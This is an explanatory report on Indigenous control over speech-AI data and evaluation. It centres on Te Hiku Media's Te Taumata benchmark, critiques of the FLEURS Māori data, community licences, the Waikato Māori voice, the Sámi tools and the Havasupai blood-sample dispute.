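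These figures measure how often the system was right about what it found, but not how much it missed. A nation that wanted a developer to remove all of its material would need to know both. *IKTRACE* also needs access to the documents, so it can't search a private dataset like Whisper's.

For a private dataset, a community might try an attacker like the one Ok and colleagues built, since it examines the model rather than the data. Even after training on known examples, their attacker scored only about seven points higher on the model trained on the five speakers' voices than on the one that wasn't. Such a small difference would be weak evidence that OpenAI had used a particular elder's voice. The company's own list of sources would be far better evidence.

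## What say does a community get over how models are evaluated?

A community that can't get its recordings out of a model can still ask how well the model works for its speakers, but the answer depends on who does the testing. A developer that uses the elder's story as test data usually decides which clips to include, how to count mistakes, what score is good enough and whether to share the results.

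A community might want any of five powers over that process:

- choosing the test data
- choosing the measure, meaning how to count mistakes, and the pass mark
- deciding who may run the test
- seeing the results and publishing them
- making a result binding, so that a developer has to hold back or withdraw a model that fails

A community can have one of these powers without the others. A nation with a private archive can choose the test data and decide who uses them, but it may have no way to keep a failed model off the market.

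### What the frameworks and licences grant

OCAP comes closest to granting these powers. The First Nations Information Governance Centre extends the control principle to "review processes", and under an older guide from the First Nations Information Governance Committee, First Nations decide what the data are for and who can use them. A First Nation that lends recordings to a speech project can therefore insist on choosing the test clips and deciding how the output is judged. If it holds the only copies, it also decides who can run the test.

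OCAP's access principle covers information about First Nations wherever it is held, but it's debatable whether a model's test score counts as such information. A word error rate of 40 percent in Cree describes the software, though a Cree speaker might argue that it also describes how well the software works for her. OCAP concerns research and records, so it doesn't cover whether a model may be sold.

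CARE's wording is broader and vaguer. Under the Global Indigenous Data Alliance's text, anyone assessing harms should do so from the perspective of the people the data relate to. That implies a say over how models are measured, since every measure depends on a view of which mistakes matter. The "authority to control" principle lets Indigenous governing bodies determine how data represent their peoples, which implies a say over test data. The responsibility principle calls for "openly available evidence" of how the use of data benefits the people concerned. That evidence could include an error rate, but a company could probably meet the requirement by issuing a press release about a scholarship. Under CARE, ethical processes should also include Indigenous representatives, but the principles don't give them a veto over a product.

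The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025) asks everyone who uses CARE to put communities' own standards first. A nation that wants these powers would therefore do best to write them into its own research rules.

The main community licences have no terms on evaluation. Te Hiku Media offers its models only through its API, so it decides who can test them. Its ban on building Māori corpora should also stop users from turning the API's transcripts into a test set. NOODL lets a dataset's provider name the benefit that users in rich countries must give, so a provider could ask for a report on how well a user's existing products handle Dholuo, though nobody seems to have tried this.

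| Power | OCAP | CARE | Papa Reo API licence | NOODL | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the test data | Granted, for the nation's own data | Implied | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Choose the measure and pass mark | Implied, for research | Implied for the measure, absent for the pass mark | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Decide who runs the test | Granted, for the nation's own data | Granted, for Indigenous data | Implied, for Te Hiku's own models | Absent | Absent |
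| See and publish results | Implied | Implied | Absent | Absent, unless the provider names it as the benefit | Absent, unless a commercial agreement adds it |
| Make a result binding | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent, unless a commercial agreement adds it |

"Granted" here means that the principle claims the power, not that anyone can enforce it.

### FLEURS

Companies and researchers often test Māori speech recognition on FLEURS, which Google researchers built to cover 102 languages. It is based on FLoRes-101, a benchmark for which professional translators translated 3,001 Wikipedia sentences into 101 languages. *Efficient Compression of Multitask Multilingual Speech Models* (2024) reports that three paid native speakers of each language then read the sentences aloud, and paid evaluators checked the recordings. Because the sentences are the same in every language, researchers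 can compare how well a model handles Welsh and Korean. The drawback is that the Māori test consists of sentences translated from English.

Te Hiku's language experts marked the Māori part as they would mark a student's work. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, in *Fit for our purpose, not yours*, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, found plenty to correct:

- Māori people appear in only four passages, all about their arrival in New Zealand some 800 years ago.
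- For heavy traffic, the translator chose *taumaha*, which means heavy like a load or a sorrow.
- Many sentences follow English grammar, and some are at beginner level.
- Macrons, the lines that mark long vowels, are often wrong, as in *tīno* for *tino* ("very").
- There seem to be only four speakers, two of whom pronounce Māori poorly.

Some speakers also misread their lines. One sentence begins "I ētahi wā ka tino hiahia te kaiako", or "sometimes the teacher really wants". The speaker says *haehae*, to slash, instead of *hiahia*, to want, and misreads four more of the fifteen words that Duncan and colleagues print. A recogniser that wrote down exactly what he said would be marked wrong on all five, a word error rate of 33 percent. A less accurate recogniser that guessed the likely sentence would score better. Duncan and colleagues don't count how many recordings have this problem, so it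 isn't clear how much it distorts the overall score.

The choice of measure also affects how accurate a model appears. On FLEURS in Māori, ElevenLabs, a company that sells speech software, gives Whisper large-v3 a word error rate of 36.5 percent. *Fleurs-SLU* (2025) gives the same model an error rate of 13.4 percent because it counts wrong characters instead of wrong words. A missing macron makes a whole word wrong under the first measure but only one character wrong under the second. A seller and a critic of the model could therefore cite different figures, both accurate, though the two tests may not have used the same clips.

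*Fleurs-SLU* also reports a character error rate of 54.7 percent in Māori for SeamlessM4T v2, a Meta model. That may only show that Meta didn't build the model for Māori speech. When a model doesn't support a language, the testers set it to the closest one it does support.

### Te Taumata

Te Hiku built its own benchmark, Te Taumata, with about ten and a half hours of speech from its radio archive and recordings of community events.

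| | Te Taumata | FLEURS in Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Words | 89,277 | 30,794 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |

FLEURS has few different sentences partly because several people read each one. The 421 sentences presumably cover only part of the dataset, since Google recorded up to 2,009 per language. The difference in content matters more than the difference in size. People in Te Taumata talk about their childhoods, the war, healthcare, and forgotten plants that used to ease pain. They interrupt each other, and many clips are only a word or two, such as *āe* ("yes").

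The benchmark has six tests, each with its own score. Three are in Māori, two mix Māori with English, and one is in New Zealand English, which is included because recognisers trained on other accents do badly on it. The most important to Te Hiku is Native Sound, with four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. The other two Māori tests cover contemporary speakers, some of whom grew up with the language in Māori-immersion schools while others learned it later. Duncan and colleagues describe three men and three women in this group, but the total of 37 speakers they report is correct only if each of the two tests has six.

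The team had not agreed on a consistent spelling when transcription began, so Te Hiku's language experts wrote rules on spelling, numbers and where one utterance ends. Elders speak slowly, and software may take a pause for the end of a sentence, so the transcribers waited until the speaker had finished the thought. One person typed each transcript and a senior expert reviewed it. If the audio was hard to make out, the two agreed on the wording.

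The word error rate of Te Hiku's model on the benchmark has fallen from 27 percent to 10 percent since the first version. Duncan and colleagues noticed that as the model got better on Native Sound, it got steadily worse on FLEURS. A customer who looked only at FLEURS would think the newer model was worse.

They suggest the cause may be that FLEURS lacks native speech like the elders'. Two other things could have contributed. The model may have specialised in Te Hiku's own archive and become worse at foreign place names, which are common in FLEURS. A model that has learned correct spelling also loses marks when the answer key contains the misspelling *tīno*, unless the scoring program removes macrons first. The paper has no experiment that would separate these explanations.

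The newer model also did slightly worse on the tests of bilingual speech and of people who grew up speaking Māori in recent decades. Te Hiku accepted this because its community's priority is to restore the sound of the old speakers. The choice is debatable, because Duncan and colleagues say contemporary speakers are the most likely to use the technology. A company that wanted as many users as possible would probably have chosen differently. But somebody has to decide whose speech matters most, and Te Hiku, which answers to five northern tribes, has a better claim to decide that for their language than a company does.

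Te Hiku used the same tests to compare its models with OpenAI's Whisper and with a Māori version of MMS, Meta's multilingual speech model. Te Hiku says its own model does better despite being much smaller, with 120 million weights against 1,550 million for Whisper's large models and about a billion for Meta's. Waatea News' *Peter Lucas Jones ranked with AI elite* (2024) gives the Te Hiku model's accuracy as 92 percent, ahead of the big international companies. NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* also gives 82 percent for speech that mixes Māori and English.

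### Keeping the test private

Te Hiku has not released Te Taumata. Duncan and colleagues explain that they made it mainly for their own language community and want to protect that community's sovereignty. They also say that others working on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks, so access isn't completely closed.

Privacy protects the recordings, many of which are of elders who have died, and keeps the test valid. If a crawler copied published clips into a training set, a model could learn the answers and score well without getting better at Māori. Reusing benchmarks makes this more likely, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Measuring what matters* found that 38 percent of the AI benchmarks it reviewed reused existing benchmarks or exams. Most developers can write new questions after a leak, but Te Hiku can't replace its recordings of speakers born before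 1930.

The drawback is that outsiders can't check the scores. Te Hiku made both the test and the model that does well on it, and publicly claimed to have beaten its rivals. I have no reason to doubt its honesty, but it could have made mistakes. Duncan and colleagues don't say whether they kept the benchmark's speakers out of the training data. If the model had trained on other recordings of the same four elders, its score on Native Sound would be too good. The paper also gives no margins of error, and with only four speakers the score could depend heavily on who they were.

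The benchmark also favours the Māori spoken in the far north, as its makers acknowledge, so a speaker from the South Island can't tell from a 10 percent error rate how well the model will handle her speech.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and certificate* distinguishes between using a benchmark as a compass, to check whether a developer's work is heading in the right direction, and as a certificate, to assure other people that the product is good. An error in a compass mostly hurts the developer, while an error in a certificate hurts the people who rely on it. Te Taumata is an excellent compass for Te Hiku and can stay private when used that way. But if Te Hiku's 92 percent comes from Te Taumata, the benchmark is also serving as a certificate, and customers have a fair reason to want an independent evaluation.

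Irish speech technology has a similar problem. Nobody can say with confidence which recogniser is best, because one leading project got its best result on private recordings, and volunteers test their models on different versions of a public dataset, with different rules for cleaning up the text.

### Ways to let others check

Te Hiku could test other developers' models itself. A developer would send its model, Te Hiku would run it on the clips using its own computers, and the developer would get back a score for each of the six tests without hearing the recordings. Te Hiku would have to limit the number of attempts. Otherwise a developer could submit a hundred slightly different versions and keep the one that scored highest, which would fit the model to the test almost as surely as training on it.

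This works when the developer shares the weights, or has already published them as OpenAI did with Whisper. It doesn't work for a model that runs only on the company's servers, because Te Hiku would have to send the recordings there. Te Hiku's charts include OpenAI's hosted Whisper service in the FLEURS comparison but not in the Te Taumata comparisons, perhaps for this reason. A contract could forbid the company to keep the audio, but Te Hiku would have to trust the company to comply.

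Te Hiku Media is also limited by its small team, and competitors might hesitate to send it their unreleased models for testing. A university or national archive could run the test for everyone and charge companies a fee, provided the tribes trusted it with the recordings.

*Position* (Cheng et al., 2025) proposes something like this for AI in general: a bank of test questions that the organisers keep renewing and publish only after a delay, as a stricter layer alongside open benchmarks. The delay lets outsiders check old scores without invalidating current ones. For a language archive, however, even delayed publication puts the recordings in the hands of strangers. Te Hiku could publish its contemporary speakers' recordings this way, if they agreed, and keep the elders' recordings private for good.

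Outsiders can also test a model on their own data. The Archive of Māori and Pacific Sound at the University of Auckland planned to run a sample of its recordings through Te Hiku's transcription tool and compare the output with human transcripts. According to the university's *Putting te reo artificial intelligence to the test*, the sample was to include other dialects, poor-quality recordings, songs and traditional chants, and the archive would share the results with other libraries and museums. Such a test may be the best answer to the doubts about Te Taumata, because it covers the areas where Te Hiku's own benchmark is weakest and doesn't require Te Hiku to release anything.

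Another joint study, *Towards Automatic Marking of Pepeha* (Watson, Allen and colleagues, 2023), compared the pronunciation marks given by trained markers with scores from Arero, a speech-recognition platform built to assess spoken Māori. It used recordings of 304 people giving a *pepeha*, a short formulaic speech in which people introduce themselves through their ancestry and land. Two of the researchers came from Te Hiku and three from the university.

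### Agreements that mention evaluation

Most agreements over Indigenous data deal with who may use the data and for what, and ignore how well the resulting tools must work. New Zealand has an exception. RNZ, the public radio broadcaster, signed an agreement with Te Hiku in December 2023 to let it use old broadcasts to improve its language tools. RNZ had never before opened its archive for AI development. Ngā Taonga, the national audiovisual archive, which looks after the recordings, then discussed the plan with Māori individuals and tribes. The three organisations settled on four conditions, which RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) sets out:

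- Nobody may make money from access to the recordings.
- RNZ supplies only material that it has already broadcast and that carries no restrictions.
- Nobody may rebroadcast or reuse the recordings except as agreed.
- There must be a review of the tools, to check that they handle dialects better and transcribe accurately, "in particular for names no longer in use".

The last condition lets the community help choose the measure, and someone in those discussions evidently knew which mistakes would hurt. Word error rate treats a lost ancestral name like any other lost word, but a family searching the archive for a great-grandmother will not find her if the software has misspelled her name.

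The published condition doesn't specify who carries out the review, what score would be good enough, whether anyone will see the results or what happens if the tools do badly. RNZ does have some leverage, because it is releasing the recordings in stages, starting with a collection that was already public. It could hold back the next batch after a poor review.

A nation negotiating with a company could fill these gaps with a one-page contract. Suppose a developer wants the elder's recordings and those of forty other speakers. The nation could withhold the recordings of eight speakers as a test set and require the developer to send it each version of the model before release. The contract could set a maximum error rate for each dialect and a separate one for personal and place names. It could also let the nation publish the scores, and let the developer use the recordings in a product only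 if the model passes. Such a contract would give the nation all five powers, but a company would sign it only if it needed the recordings enough.

Nobody seems to have published a contract like that. The few existing terms, such as the end-of-project review in the Far North District Council's template, cover conduct instead.

### Community testing since 2025

Few Indigenous-led benchmarks seem to have followed Te Taumata, but Indigenous people have taken part in evaluation in other ways.

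In New Zealand, researchers Keegan and Eng built a synthetic Māori voice from under eight hours of recordings. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports a word error rate of 6.78 percent. Testers usually measure this for a synthetic voice by having a person or a speech recogniser transcribe the audio and comparing the transcript with the script. A recogniser's own mistakes can affect the score, and a voice can be clear and still sound wrong. So the team also had a professional Māori evaluator rate the voice for naturalness, pronunciation and expressiveness, and asked 68 fluent speakers to listen to both human and synthetic audio. This evaluation involved more human judgement than FLEURS scores do.

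*Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) describes work with educators in Hawaiʻi to design tools for checking AI systems. It reports that models mistranslate *moʻolelo*, traditional stories and histories, and leave out the ʻokina, a Hawaiian consonant that looks like an apostrophe. The ʻokina is the only difference between *kou* ("your") and *koʻu* ("my"). A teacher would notice a missing ʻokina at once, but a scoring program that strips out punctuation before counting errors could easily remove the ʻokina too and fail to count the mistake.

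The Inuit partners in *IKTRACE* wanted control over how writers portray their communities, as well as over the data. Its developers hope the categories they created will also help check how existing AI systems represent Indigenous knowledge. This would evaluate something that error rates don't measure, but community members still have to validate the categories.

Companies are also involving speakers. Microsoft's *Paza* combines speech models for Kenyan languages with a benchmark that compares them with rival systems, and community feedback guided the later rounds of fine-tuning. Speakers therefore influence the models but don't control the benchmark, and Microsoft still decides when a model is good enough.

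*Whose Facts Count?* (2026), an audit of language model benchmarks, argues that the communities an AI system affects should help define the evaluation criteria, and that benchmarks should allow for oral tradition and disputed history. It also recommends that evaluators disclose how they chose topics, what they counted as correct, who the raters were and how they dealt with contamination. A private benchmark could disclose all of this without releasing any recordings. Te Hiku already discloses most of it, and could cover the rest by stating whether any of its test speakers are in the training data.

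### What no community can do

No Māori organisation can stop a company from testing models on FLEURS. Google released it under a Creative Commons licence that requires only attribution, according to a University of Waikato report on Māori language models. Te Hiku's team has questioned the makers' right to use Indigenous data, but the licence still lets others use the dataset.

A community also can't make a developer test on Te Taumata or publish the results. On a page comparing its product with Whisper and others, ElevenLabs reports a word error rate of 15.6 percent for Māori transcription on the FLEURS benchmark. ElevenLabs' *Free Maori Speech to Text Transcription* gives 3.1 percent on the same benchmark. The lower figure may be for a newer version, but a Māori customer has to guess. If a false figure misled her, she could complain to a consumer regulator, which might make the company correct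 the figure but couldn't make it run a better test.

Governments sometimes give test results legal force. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) cites the European Union's AI Act, which uses benchmarks to classify the most capable general-purpose models and under which benchmarks should also help show that high-risk systems are accurate and robust. A Sámi language body could ask to help write such benchmarks, but the Act gives it no vote on them, and most speech recognisers don't count as high-risk. Without a contract, no community has a power like the one the Act gives regulators.

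Communities can test a published model themselves and announce the result, as Te Hiku did with Whisper. They can also complain in public, as Peter-Lucas Jones of Te Hiku did in September 2024 about how Google Maps pronounces Māori place names. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) reports his view that global companies set a much lower standard for Māori, and that the bigger problem is that no proficient speakers help to make their tools. In Scoop's (2024) version of the story, he called it unacceptable that AI tools and global technology companies still lag in Māori pronunciation.

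Google now has a new AI voice for Māori place names, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Te reo Maori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (2026). The change came almost two years after Jones's criticism, and it's hard to tell whether the criticism led to it.

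## Where has Indigenous control of AI data succeeded?

Control of its data should let a community decide who uses its recordings and also get tools that work. Te Hiku Media, the broadcaster behind the Kaitiakitanga licence and the Te Taumata benchmark, has done both, whereas a locked archive provides only control over use and a company's speech recogniser provides working tools at best. No other Indigenous organisation is known to have got as far with speech recognition.

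### How Te Hiku Media got its data

Te Hiku Media began in December 1990 as the radio station of five tribes in New Zealand's far north. Its staff interviewed elders on air and took tape recorders to community events, such as the opening of ancestral houses. Without intending to, they built up a large amount of training data. NVIDIA puts the archive at about 1,000 hours of native speakers, some of them born in the late 19th century. The ITU, the United Nations telecommunications agency, gives a figure of 3,500 hours in *How AI is helping revitalise indigenous languages*.

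In May 2013 the station Te Hiku Media met native speakers of Māori, most of them elders, at a marae near Kaitāia. The station's own history, *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora* (2022), traces its move into digital technology to two resolutions passed there. The elders wanted their stories online because cassettes in boxes were no use to the 84 percent of tribal members who live outside the far north.

Te Hiku refused to put the recordings on YouTube or Facebook, which would have hosted them for free, because anyone who uploads material grants the company rights over it. Google's terms, for example, let it make new works from what people upload. Keoni Mahelona, an engineer, led the work on a separate platform, which opened in 2014. About twenty Māori radio stations now use it, and each decides who can see its material.

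Jones then wanted to show a transcript beside each interview so that learners could look up words. Few people knew the language well enough to type the transcripts, and a speech recogniser couldn't help until somebody had transcribed enough audio to train it. Many learners who couldn't transcribe an elder could still read a sentence aloud, so Te Hiku wrote sentences and asked people to record them, according to Pulitzer Center's *A New Vision of Artificial Intelligence for the People* (2022). Each written sentence then served as the transcript of its recording.

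Elders came to the station and read the first phrases, but this was too slow. In 2018, with a government grant, Te Hiku offered $5,000 to the group that sent in the most recordings. The team contacted every Māori community group it could find, including dance troupes and canoe-racing teams. In ten days, about 2,500 people made some 200,000 recordings, a total of 310 hours. One teacher, Te Mihinga Komene, recorded 4,000 phrases herself. The prize came to about $16 for each hour of labelled speech, but that leaves out staff time and the nearly thirty years of broadcasting without which few people would have taken part.

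Komene says Te Hiku promised to act as guardian of the recordings while the speakers kept ownership of their audio. The volunteers knew they were teaching a computer, but consent is less clear for the older archive. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* (2025) reports that Te Hiku builds its models only from material that people contributed with full consent. However, one elder, born in the 1890s, gave her interview to a radio station and must have died long before anyone there thought of speech recognition. The tribes let Jones digitise the archive, and the 2013 meeting backed putting it online, but neither decision was about training a model. Te Hiku's claim to use the old recordings therefore rests on the tribes' collective authority, which is fairly strong grounds because the five tribes own the station.

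### Language experts who can stop a release

Te Hiku's first model, adapted from free Mozilla Foundation software, reached 86 percent accuracy. That figure probably came from an easier test than Te Taumata, on which an early version got 27 percent of words wrong. The team has since switched to NVIDIA's free toolkit and expanded its training data from about 400 hours to 5,000.

*Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) shows what control of the data makes possible. Te Hiku's speech recogniser used to lose text when one speaker took over from another in an interview. The engineers trained a new version that fixed much of this and lowered the word error rate, but the language specialists who read its transcripts found that it no longer recognised a feature of northern speech.

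People in the far north often pronounce *wh* as "h", so that *whakarongo* ("to listen") sounds like "hakarongo", but everyone spells it with *wh*. Earlier versions of the model handled this correctly, but the new one sometimes turned *whakamua* ("forward") into *haka mua*, which is gibberish. The specialists refused to let the new model be used, even though it scored better.

The team suspected that adding 930 hours of English had taught the model to write "h" whenever the audio contained an h sound. It added about 90 hours from the Kōrero Māori collection, which grew out of the 2018 campaign and includes many regional accents, and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. The mistake went away and the word error rate fell again, though it's unclear which addition worked because the team made both at once. A company with the same problem might not have noticed it, and would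 have had no such collection to draw on.

Nine of the eleven people on the data science project were Indigenous, and each review included three or four engineers and two or three language specialists. The team is tiny by commercial standards, but few language communities have a data science team.

### Refusals, computers and public money

Duolingo also sought Māori recordings for its language lessons, and the American translation firm Lionbridge asked Māori speakers and academics for recordings. Te Hiku's team called Lionbridge's request "indigenous data theft". Jones objected that companies would sell the language back to the people whose parents had been beaten for speaking it.

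Taiuru, who also questions who may speak for Māori, praises Te Hiku's work but notes that it had a conflict of interest in criticising Lionbridge. Te Hiku was asking the same speakers for the same kind of recordings, so a rival's failure helped it. That doesn't make its criticism wrong, and speakers who preferred to sell their recordings to Lionbridge were still free to do so.

Te Hiku relied on free software from Mozilla and NVIDIA and bought its main computer at half price. A defender of open data could fairly complain that it benefits from other people's openness while keeping its own data closed. The best reply is that giving away recordings of people's grandparents is different from giving away code, as Mozilla did.

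Te Hiku trains its models on Ōrongonui, a computer in Kaitāia with eight NVIDIA A100 chips, so it never has to send the recordings to a cloud company. This gives Te Hiku what OCAP calls possession of the data.

Public money paid for most of this. An early grant placed Mahelona at the station to build its technical skills, according to Waatea News' *Papa Reo digital vision wins science fund backing* (2019). The largest award came in October 2019, when the government gave Te Hiku and a partner, Dragonfly Data Science, 13 million New Zealand dollars over seven years, as RNZ's *Digital platform to ease access of te reo Māori* (2019) reported. The project, Papa Reo, is one of four that share $49 million between 2020 and 2027, and The IBR's *Teaching the machines to speak* notes that it is the only one not led by a university. Just under $2 million a year is very little for an AI laboratory, but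 it let Te Hiku hire engineers for years at a time, which a series of small grants would not have done.

### The tools now in use

The Kaituhi transcription tool and the Rongo pronunciation app are publicly available, and an educational company has been building its own pronunciation app on Te Hiku's tools. In August 2025, a further $1 million went to a pronunciation tool that researchers in Auckland are developing with Te Hiku (University of Auckland, *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost*, 2025). In 2023, Te Hiku and the TalkLink Trust also began studying whether they could make a synthetic Māori voice for disabled people who use speech devices (Waatea News, 2025).

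It is harder to say how many people use Papa Reo's tools. The yearly updates in *Data Science platform*, a page by MBIE, the ministry that funds Papa Reo, mention new tools, awards and conference invitations but give no user numbers. Jones has long accepted that reaching every Māori speaker would mean working with phone makers, and that the licence should set the terms when that happens.

So far, one large company has worked with an organisation other than Te Hiku. *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reports that Google developed its new Māori voice for Maps with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the government's Māori Language Commission. The commission has a good claim to advise on pronunciation, but its involvement means that Te Hiku can set terms for its own data without being able to make Google depend on that data.

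Papa Reo's seven-year term ends in 2027. In May 2026 the New Zealand Government set aside $48 million over four years for Māori broadcasting, to fund new programmes, training and help with digital change (*Budget invests in the future of te reo Māori*, 2026). Te Hiku could qualify for some of this money, but the announcement includes no commitment to fund speech models.

### A voice from under eight hours of recordings

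A smaller project has also succeeded at the University of Waikato, where Te Taka Keegan and his master's student Kingsley Eng built a text-to-speech system that reads written Māori aloud. Te Hiku had already made a synthetic Māori voice, but this was the first in the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect.

A synthetic voice has to copy only one person, whereas a recogniser must understand thousands. Ngaringi Katipa, a translator and teacher from the region, agreed to provide the voice, and the project paid her. She first read passages from books, which gave 4.5 hours of audio. She then read lists of sentences and rare words that Keegan's brother Peter, a linguist, had compiled to fill the gaps. The cleaned recordings totalled 7 hours and 45 minutes.

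Māori spelling marks differences in vowel length that English speakers tend to miss. *Keke* means cake, *kēkē* means armpit and *kekē* means to creak. Eng first gave the model plain letters, then a description of each word's sounds. The descriptions worked far better because the model no longer had to learn the pronunciation rules from so little audio. He tested three open-source designs and chose Piper, which can run offline on an ordinary computer.

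The finished voice had a word error rate of 6.78 percent, or about one word in fifteen. When 68 fluent speakers compared it with human recordings, they correctly identified which was which 65 percent of the time, while guessing would have given about 50 percent. The voice is therefore convincing, but listeners could still often tell. Some of the listeners were Katipa's relatives, who know her voice well, which probably raised the figure.

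The money came from Google. Keegan received an email offering funds he hadn't asked for and at first suspected a hoax, according to the University of Waikato's *A voice for the future* (2025). The gift had no conditions, and Google took no stake in the result. The university won't disclose the amount but calls it substantial.

Keegan says the voice belongs to Katipa in ordinary intellectual property terms, but in Māori terms it belongs to the collective, because she inherited it from her ancestors and must protect it for her grandchildren. The first claim may be too simple, because the university arranged the recordings and so probably holds the copyright in them unless a contract says otherwise. Keegan wants to hand guardianship to Katipa's three tribes, Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, and has not released the model publicly.

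In September 2025 the University of Waikato expected the AI voice to be ready within a couple of months. The following February it was still in testing, according to Te Ao Māori News' *University of Waikato AI voice project backs Māori-led ‘sovereign AI’* (2026). By May the software was ready, but Keegan was still talking to the tribes about who should hold it. A Wellington company, Catalyst IT, has donated web hosting and computing for one year, after which somebody will have to pay for them.

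Keegan offers the method as a template for other tribes. He also sees a "clear possibility", in 1News' *What is real?* (2025), of reviving a lost voice or way of speaking from old recordings. That would be a much harder case than Katipa's, because a dead speaker can't agree to it.

### Beyond New Zealand

The nearest successes are in the Pacific, where related languages let researchers build on Te Hiku's work. A Cook Islands researcher started from the Māori data and reached roughly 70 percent accuracy with only tens of hours of new recordings. *Development of Community-Oriented Text-to-Speech Models* (James, Coto-Solano and colleagues) describes a synthetic voice for Cook Islands Māori made in continued collaboration with speakers. Te Hiku has also built a Hawaiian voice.

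Michael Running Wolf, an engineer of Northern Cheyenne descent, leads First Languages AI Reality, a Quebec-based programme that aims to build speech recognisers for Indigenous languages across North America. He and his wife, Caroline, had earlier begun work on Makah, a language of the Pacific north-west coast. Caroline said they hadn't considered it until they heard about Te Hiku.

Building a speech recogniser is much harder for Makah than for Māori. Makah had only about a dozen speakers in 2022, so each would have to read aloud for about 26 hours to match Te Hiku's ten-day campaign. A Makah word can also express a whole sentence, so speech will keep containing words that were not in the model's training data. The programme working on Makah is still building its models and doesn't appear to have released a recogniser for everyday use.

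Sámi language technology is much further along, though it took a different approach. Two groups at the Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø, Giellatekno and Divvun, have worked on it since the early 2000s. Divvun began as a project of the Sámi Parliament, the elected body that represents Sámi in Norway. The groups have made spelling checkers and phone keyboards for several Sámi languages, as well as synthetic voices. Linguists build most of these tools by writing explicit rules for grammar and vocabulary, which suits languages with few texts and avoids much of the dispute over training data.

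Most of the code is open, so the Sámi groups don't control later uses the way Te Hiku does. Their main frustration has been with software companies, whose programs often don't let users install a Sámi spelling checker. Te Hiku has the same difficulty getting its tools onto phones.

### What the successes had to start with

| | Te Hiku Media | Waikato voice | Sámi tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing archive | Thousands of hours of radio | None needed | Text collections, dictionaries and grammars |
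| Trusted institution | Station that five tribes own | University, with three tribes as intended guardians | University group with roots in the Sámi Parliament |
| Engineers | Its own team | A professor and a student | Permanent staff |
| Money | Seven years of public funding | One gift from Google | Long-term public funding |
| Result | Several tools in public use | Voice built, guardianship under discussion in May 2026 | Tools in everyday use for years |

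The Waikato case suggests that a community can make one good tool without an archive or steady funding. But the two projects that have kept their tools running and improved them for years both had long-term public money and staff who stayed.

New Zealand's tribal radio stations give a rough idea of how rarely a community has archives, trust, engineers and long-term funding together. In 2021 there were 21 stations, all with ties to their communities and many presumably with old tapes. They share a language, a legal system and a government that funds Māori media, yet only Te Hiku is known to have built its own speech recogniser. This suggests that archives and trust are fairly common, while engineers and seven-year grants are not. Te Hiku found its chief engineer, Mahelona, partly because he met Jones at a swimming club barbecue.

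Te Hiku also had advantages that another community can't acquire. Māori has an alphabet, sounds and word structure that software designed for English can handle, and enough speakers to hold a ten-day competition. Jason Edward Lewis, who helps run the Indigenous AI Network, told the Pulitzer Center that most communities are too small for such "happy accidents". Very few of the about 3,000 languages that UNESCO considers threatened are likely to have all these advantages.

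Smaller communities could share an institution, as the Māori stations share Te Hiku's platform, if they trusted it with their recordings. Hill reports that people at Papawai Marae are still planning how to host their own data, and that the technologist Amber Craig will hold a gathering there on the future of Māori data from 11 to 13 December 2026.

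## Where have agreements over Indigenous data failed, and why?

Te Hiku Media avoided most disputes with outsiders by keeping its own recordings and hiring its own engineers. Most communities can't do that, so they rely on agreements with a university, a company or a government. (In the Whisper dispute, OpenAI had no agreement with Māori to break.) Such agreements have gone wrong in at least four ways: outsiders have used the material for things people had not accepted, claimed to own it, failed to deliver what they had promised, or kept the data and been slow to share them.

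### Use beyond consent: the Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a tribe of about 650 people who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon. Diabetes was so common among them that many had to leave the canyon for dialysis. In 1989 a member asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University who had worked with the tribe since 1963, to look into it. Martin brought in a geneticist, Therese Markow.

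The fullest account of what followed is in the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), which draws mostly on an investigation that the university's governing board paid for. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia. Martin told her the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but she almost immediately applied for a grant to study it among them, and she got the money.

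The Havasupai tribal council and the people who gave blood consented to different research. In May 1990 the council authorised research into a genetic link to diabetes, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. The form that roughly 100 donors signed was much broader, allowing research to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow later told the New York Times that she had kept the form simple because English was a second language for many Havasupai (reposted as Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement*, 2010). But Floranda Uqualla, who recruited donors, remembered telling people that their blood might lead to a cure for diabetes.

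According to the court, researchers took blood from more than 200 Havasupai people between 1990 and 1992, and in return the university let 15 members of the tribe take summer courses free. By November 1991 Markow had reported that genes did not explain the tribe's diabetes. The samples stayed in a university freezer, and researchers at Arizona State and elsewhere kept using them. Their work led to at least four doctoral dissertations and to papers on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration from Asia. The migration papers conflicted with the Havasupai belief that their people began in the canyon, an origin the tribe's vice chairman called the basis of their sovereign rights.

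The Havasupai tribe found out in March 2003 how its blood samples were being used, when Carletta Tilousi, who had given blood, attended a doctoral student's presentation and asked whether he had permission to use them. In May the tribe banished the university's employees from its reservation, but this had no effect on the samples in the university's freezer.

The tribe and 52 of its members filed separate suits in 2004. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe had brought on its members' behalf, which is a bad sign for protecting collective rights in court. A state judge then dismissed both cases because the plaintiffs' letters of claim hadn't properly justified the sums they asked for. The appeals court revived the cases in November 2008 without deciding whether anyone had done wrong.

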